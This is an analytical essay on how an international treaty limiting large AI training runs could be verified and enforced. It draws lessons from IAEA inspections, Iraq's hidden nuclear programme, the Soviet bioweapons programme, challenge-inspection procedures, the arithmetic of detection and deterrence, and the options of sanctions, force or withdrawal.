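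Analysts at the IAEA sort new entries in their database every day, many spending less than an hour on it, and use the results in a yearly review of each country. Epoch AI's public catalogue of data centres already does some of this for AI. Inspectors could use it to see where a declaration looked wrong, though it couldn't prove a violation.

Counting is a weaker check on chips than on uranium. If someone removes uranium from a store, the next count comes up short. But an operator can use 10,000 chips for a forbidden run and return them all to their declared work before the inspector arrives, and the count will still match the inventory. An AI inspectorate therefore has to check what the chips did, which has no real equivalent in counting uranium.

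AI inspectors would also have less time than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month. Ten thousand H100 chips can do enough training computation in three days to reach the limit in MIRI's proposed ban.

Nuclear inspectors can use cotton swabs to pick up particles of enriched uranium, which can remain on walls and equipment for years after a building is cleaned. This may be their most valuable tool, and AI inspectors would have no equivalent, because a deleted training run leaves no comparable trace in the room. AI inspectors would need records that outsiders had secured during the run.

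The IAEA's work shows that routine inspection is possible on a large scale. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that it checks only selected facilities in the five officially recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China. The IAEA has never had to verify that either country is keeping to a limit on its most important weapons programme, and an AI treaty would require something close to that.

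### Iraq: cheating beside the inspectors

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but the facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992), written by a former member of the agency's Iraq team.

In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor at Tuwaitha. The next year Iraq began secret work there on enriching uranium, which means increasing the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Two former inspectors, Davis and Kay, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the effort cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. Its main method used giant magnets to separate uranium atoms by weight. The United States had abandoned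 that method after the Second World War, and Western intelligence agencies overlooked the possibility that others would use it.

The inspectors missed some of this work even though it took place almost next to them. The rules allowed them to check declared material only at certain points, so they couldn't enter other buildings on the same site. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but Davis and Kay found no record that any state had requested one in Iraq or supplied evidence to support one.

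Iraq also planned to exploit the time between inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, it intended to wait for the routine inspection of November 1990, then immediately take uranium that the agency knew about and turn it into metal for a weapon by April 1991, but Allied bombing began before then.

After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare everything and admit inspectors. The first team arrived on 14 May. At Tarmiya, a site Iraq described as a transformer factory, the team noticed far more electrical equipment than such a factory would need. The site had a 175-megawatt substation, enough to power about 175,000 H100 chips. During the inspectors' visit, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the secret programme, and reconnaissance photographs showed crews digging up large metal discs and moving them.

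On 23 June inspectors found the equipment at a military base, but guards kept them out for three days, and by the time they got in, it was gone. On 28 June they arrived at another base without warning. While guards blocked the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. Their colleagues chased the convoy and photographed the magnets, and Iraqi security men fired on them. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment programmes. In September inspectors found papers in Baghdad that proved Iraq had been designing a bomb. When they refused to give the papers back, guards held them in a car park for four days.

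Routine inspections had detected none of this in nine years. The evidence came from a lost war, a defector, foreign intelligence and a surprise visit. An inspector interviewed by PNNL, an American national laboratory, called the powers that inspectors had in Iraq after the war "dream conditions", but a country that has not been defeated is unlikely to grant such powers.

The IAEA changed its ordinary practice. It began regularly using satellite images and environmental samples, according to *IAEA safeguards additional protocol*, from Australia's foreign ministry. It also became willing to use intelligence from governments, which it probably would have refused before. In 1997 its members agreed on a model Additional Protocol. According to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, states that accept it declare much more about their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places,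 and the agency can question whether a declaration is complete.

Stronger rules have not made inspectors' conclusions quick or certain. Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, which reproduces the agency's own summary, reports that 137 states with comprehensive agreements had the protocol in force in 2024. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it was still looking for undeclared activity in 61 others. Inspectors can also lose access. In November 2025, five months after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA (2025) had still not regained full access there.

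An AI agreement could copy several of these reforms from the start by letting inspectors enter any building on a declared site, accept tips from intelligence agencies and make some visits without notice. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) recommends setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The IAEA lacked such a precedent in Iraq, where it had a power that it had never used and that nobody was in the habit of asking for.

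Iraq's equipment was also easier to recognise than a hidden AI project would be. Magnets several metres across have few innocent uses, so inspectors' photographs of them were almost enough to prove a violation. A photograph of AI servers on a truck would show only that someone owns them, and inspectors would still have to show that the owner had failed to declare them or had used them for a forbidden run.

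### The Soviet Union: a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development and production of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, had a veto.

The Soviet government greatly expanded its secret programme at about the time it signed the treaty. It put much of the work under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. The buildings and equipment could be used for either weapons or medical work, so satellite pictures proved little.

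The first serious clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The United States raised the matter the following year but had no right to visit. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson did not reach the city until 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

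People who had worked in the programme exposed its full extent. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and revealed how large it was. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced the programme was meant for weapons. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed and ordered it to stop. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States that year.

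Inspection practice changed much less after this case than it did after Iraq. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's biological laboratories. They made several visits to civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military ones and the arrangement lapsed. Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspectors would have had to look closely at ordinary biotechnology companies, whose trade secrets the United States wanted to protect. The convention still has no verification system.

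American AI companies would have the same objection, and military AI can be hidden inside a commercial data centre as easily as weapons work was hidden inside a vaccine institute. The physical evidence is different, though, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a few cells, while a developer still needs thousands of chips and several megawatts of power to train a leading model. The two cases become more alike once training is over, because neither chip records nor power meters will show where copies of the weights are.

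Governments also accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification for a reason that may not apply to AI. According to the Oxford Martin School, the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, partly because they had nuclear weapons to fall back on. If they come to believe that one hidden training run could give a rival a decisive advantage, they are unlikely to sign an AI treaty without verification.

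## What would follow a suspected violation

Evidence of a forbidden training run is of little use unless governments can act on it. Researchers have written much less about how governments would respond to a violation than about how they would detect one. Koopmanschap and Barten count dispute resolution and penalties among the parts of an AI agreement but leave both out of their study. Six of the eight proposals they reviewed include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that one party suspects. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives the most detail on what would happen before and after such a visit.

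### From an alarm to an inspection

Under the draft treaty, a government that suspected another of a violation would normally start by asking it for an explanation. If the answer didn't settle the matter, the suspicious government could take the case to the treaty's Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | any party to the treaty | the accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within 5 days |
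| Challenge inspection | both council members must agree | none for the vote; then 24 hours to let inspectors in |
| Finding of a violation | both council members must agree | none |
| Penalty under the treaty | both council members must agree | none |
| Action by one state alone | the state that acts, with a council review afterwards | none |

Scher and colleagues modelled much of this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to explain itself. They shortened this to five because AI develops quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

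A government with credible evidence could also request an inspection immediately. If it asked for an explanation first, it might wait five days for the answer and another day for inspectors to get in, plus however long the council took to vote. The next table shows how long a prohibited run would take at 40% of full speed.

| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
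| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |

Even if monitors detected a run as soon as it began, a six-day procedure would take too long in three of these nine cases. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, the same procedure would leave more than three weeks to intervene. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce in time, but it also lets developers build more capable systems without breaking the rules.

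At a declared facility, inspectors might be able to act within hours. The draft's technical body can order a pause in an approved run. Koopmanschap and Barten regard shutting down the whole facility as a dependable last resort, because the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. The operator still has to obey, or its government has to force it to. An agreement would need to settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how soon the operator must cut the power.

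### How an accused government could delay

If the United States suspected a violation at a site in China, China could block the inspection by refusing its consent in the council. The United States could do the same for a site on its own territory. Challenge inspections under the draft would therefore work best against third countries, even though the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power.

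By contrast, inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention go ahead by default. According to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, three quarters of the convention's executive council must vote within 12 hours to stop one, for example because they consider the request frivolous or abusive. The council may not delay the inspectors while it deliberates. Under this rule, a council of two would need both votes to stop a visit, so the accused state couldn't block it alone.

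A state can still delay an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It may negotiate how much inspectors see, and it has up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. With the 12 hours' notice before they arrive, that comes to five days. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, so nobody knows how well the system would work in a real dispute.

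Under the AI draft, an accused state could also object to the inspectors, since both it and the government that requested the visit must approve the team. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to prevent long disputes over names. In the 24 hours before entry, foreign officials could watch the site and check every person and vehicle that left. This should stop a convoy like the one that carried Iraq's magnets away in 1991, but it wouldn't stop someone inside from deleting records or sending a model out over a network cable.

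The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the council changes the number. On Parshall's main assumptions, finding a run of 10^26 FLOP split among small American sites would take about 2,650 random visits a year. A government could use challenge inspections to follow up a good tip, but the limit is too low for searching at random.

### Why a late discovery is worth so little

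Inspectors can't eliminate a trained model by destroying what they find, as they could with Iraq's enrichment equipment. A model with 100 billion weights fits on a portable drive. If the operator has made copies, seizing the data centre won't recover them, and inspectors can't prove that they have found every copy.

Daley writes that a regime that detects a training run only after the operator has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". He wants chips to report on a run while it is in progress, and a fast procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

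Confiscating the chips would still help, because serving a model to millions of users, or running thousands of copies for research, takes a lot of hardware. But the violator could keep using the model on a small scale. The draft would let anyone own up to sixteen H100s without registering them, which is enough memory to hold the weights of six copies of a model this size.

### How much proof is enough?

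Most alarms may be false even if the detector is good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 sites contain a forbidden run, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the innocent sites. It would raise 90 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, so the chance that any particular alarm was genuine would be

90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

A 15% chance that a flagged site has committed a violation seems enough to justify asking questions or inspecting the site. Few governments would want to impose sanctions on that basis, and even fewer would want to bomb the site. If inspectors visited every flagged site, confirmed 90% of the real violations and wrongly reported violations at 1% of the innocent sites, they would accuse 81 guilty sites and about 5 innocent ones. About 94% of their accusations would be correct, provided that whatever misled the detector didn't also mislead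 the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues ask for "credible information" before an inspection and "credible evidence" before a state uses force. They also say force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but they don't say how certain a government must be that the violation is real. A final treaty would be better if it required stronger proof for heavier penalties.

An agreement could avoid some arguments about evidence by making obstruction itself an offence. *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by Panda and James McKeon, explains that under nuclear inspection a state breaks the rules if it refuses safeguards or if inspectors catch it violating them. This is a sensible rule, but obstruction is poor evidence of what a site contains, as governments learned when Iraq obstructed inspectors and the weapons programme they suspected was never found.

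### Three inspections or seven

Governments can also set the standard of proof so high that they never reach an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they failed to agree on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

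Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements, not scientific ones, about how much doubt a government could live with. A hypothetical example shows why science couldn't settle the matter. If the Soviet Union had 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three visits would give them a 3% chance of reaching the site of a single secret test, and seven would give them 7%. Over ten years with one secret test a year, the chance of reaching at least one site would be 26% with three visits a year and 52% with seven. Seven is better, but a negotiator who wanted certainty would reject both, and one who thought a 26% risk of exposure would deter Moscow could accept either.

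Opponents of the test ban also had a real technical problem to cite. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard the cavity would be to dig and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, in which some objections will expose real defects and others will be attempts to kill the agreement. Some of the questions to be settled are already known, such as how small an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly.

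He also describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying gives inspectors less access. Its rival then has more doubts, and politicians who dislike the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the fear of spying worse. Better technology may not break the circle, because an AI system that can find a hidden training run in a rival's data can also find other secrets there.

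Daley suggests making such disputes harder to manufacture by having a panel that both sides trust test evasion methods in advance. The panel would publish how often inspectors would detect the methods but keep the methods secret. International scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but they took two decades, and an AI panel would have to work in much shorter cycles.

### When cheating pays

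The deterrence condition that Parshall uses comes from a textbook on inspections by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty. If q is the probability of detection, cheating pays on average when

q × penalty < (1 − q) × gain,

or when q is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the gain is four times the penalty, that threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so inspectors need more than an 80% chance of detecting the violation. With a 75% chance, the violator would still come out ahead on average, because 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. With an 85% chance, it would lose by the same amount.

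This calculation holds only if a penalty always follows detection. An ally might veto the penalty, or other governments might decide that imposing it would do them too much harm. If the violator thinks the chance of being penalized after detection is only one in four, the expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.25, and the required chance of detection rises to 4 ÷ 4.25, or about 94%.

The formula also assumes that a violator who is caught gains nothing. That is reasonable if inspectors stop the run halfway, but not if they discover it after the operator has copied the finished model. The violator would then keep the gain whether or not it was caught, so its average return would be gain − q × penalty. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 1, this is 3 even if detection is certain (q = 1). Raising the detection rate would not deter such a violator unless inspectors also detected the run sooner.

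A government can usually deter a company under its jurisdiction, because it can imprison the managers and close the business. A state that expects AI to bring it a decisive military or economic advantage is much harder to deter. If its leaders value success a thousand times as much as they fear the penalty, deterring them requires a 99.9% chance of detection, and no method in the literature comes close to offering that against a state. Success might also make the violator too powerful to punish afterwards.

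How much a leader expects to gain from cheating depends on what that leader believes. One who shared MIRI's fear that superintelligence would kill everyone would expect to lose by building it, and so would not need to be deterred. The danger comes from a leader who thinks the fears are exaggerated, or who expects a rival to cheat and wants to build superintelligence first.

### Sanctions, chips and force

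In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council can respond to a violation by imposing extra monitoring or restrictions, making the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "protective actions." Since the council decides by consensus, neither the United States nor China would face any of these penalties without agreeing to it.

A government could appeal to the UN Security Council instead, but both countries have vetoes there too. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes to recommend a peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

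Even unanimous sanctions can fail. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons and tested more. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but that was nine years after the first UN sanctions. In nine years, 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed could do more than a thousand times as much computation as the limit in MIRI's proposed ban.

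Chip cut-offs would affect an AI programme more directly, but a state could continue to use the chips it already had. The threat is also weaker against China because it already faces American export controls, though Washington could offer to lift them in return for cooperation. Daley suggests milder, graduated consequences, such as tighter inspections or suspending access to each other's markets. These are easier to impose, so a potential violator is more likely to expect them.

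If these measures fail, the draft lets a state sabotage computers, seize chips or attack a data centre. The state would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack on a state. Lawyers dispute whether it allows a strike even when an attack seems imminent, and the case for striking over a secret training run is much weaker.

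Past attacks on Iran show that force can set a nuclear programme back. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010 with the Stuxnet malware, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. After those strikes, inspectors lost much of their access. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American attack on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a war between nuclear powers, and a promise not to retaliate would offer little protection once missiles had landed. Both governments know this, so the threat of attack may not be credible enough to deter either of them.

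### Leaving the agreement openly

A state may also withdraw openly rather than keep hiding a violation. The draft lets any party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, the state would have to hand over its registered chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face protective actions if it tried to build superintelligence.

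This condition is extraordinary, and a state determined to leave could ignore it and send the inspectors home. Everyone would know at once, but other governments would have to stop the state before it finished a training run. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. If the parties had destroyed the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people benefit from using them, and accepted that other governments would have less warning.

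Several measures have been suggested to make leaving an agreement harder. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, require several governments to renew each chip's licence, or put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. All of these would make a penalty immediate, but each government would be giving a rival or a host country the power to switch off part of its economy.

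### Can anyone compel a great power?

Some critics reject an AI treaty because they think China would break it and nobody would enforce it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would hold American companies to the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore them. They recall that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles between the wars but lacked the will to enforce it, and they say the Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping arms control treaties. They would prefer the United States and its allies to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and expertise for as long as possible.

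Versailles is a warning that better sensors may not be enough, because the victors had plenty of evidence and still did nothing. The record with the Soviet Union and Russia is more mixed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, but under political pressure it admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The outcome was worse with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty.

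Dodge and Hochberg call verification almost impossible and propose denying China chips instead, but that also has an enforcement problem. A government would have to find out where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. The policy would not limit American developers either, so it offers little to people who fear dangerous AI regardless of who builds it.

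Supporters of an agreement think it can work without an authority above the United States and China. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that mass unemployment, terrorism or rogue AI agents would hurt both countries wherever the technology came from, so each has reason to want the other to be careful. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies and read their internal messages, code and computing records. The inspectors could then see a forbidden computing job while it was running. If either country expelled the inspectors, the other would have a clear warning and could respond with export controls, sabotage of suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs.

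Expelling inspectors is easier to interpret than an unusual power reading, but this arrangement covers only companies that both sides know about. For hidden projects, the commentary relies on chip records, satellite images and electricity data, which are least reliable when a state is doing the hiding. It also warns that sabotage by rivals could escalate into a wider conflict, yet it depends on the threat of sabotage to sustain the agreement.

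Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which both countries may continue to train large models but must declare each run above a threshold and let the other monitor it. If one country violated the agreement, the other would stop restraining itself, a penalty that needs no vote in any council. Suppose a state secretly starts a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, and its rival finds out on the tenth day. If the rival has the same number of chips and everything ready, it can finish its own run ten days after the violator. Early warning shortens the violator's lead and so reduces the gain from cheating, even if nobody can impose a punishment.

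The result is very different if the two sides have unequal numbers of chips. With five times as many chips, the rival would need only six days and would finish well before the violator. With a fifth as many, it would finish about four months behind. Warning therefore protects the stronger country much better than the weaker one, but the stronger country may be less interested in an agreement. Daley thinks that if a large enough lead would last, the leader would have no reason to accept monitoring that might help its rival catch up. A race between two governments to finish their largest training runs is also what Scher and colleagues meant their treaty to prevent.
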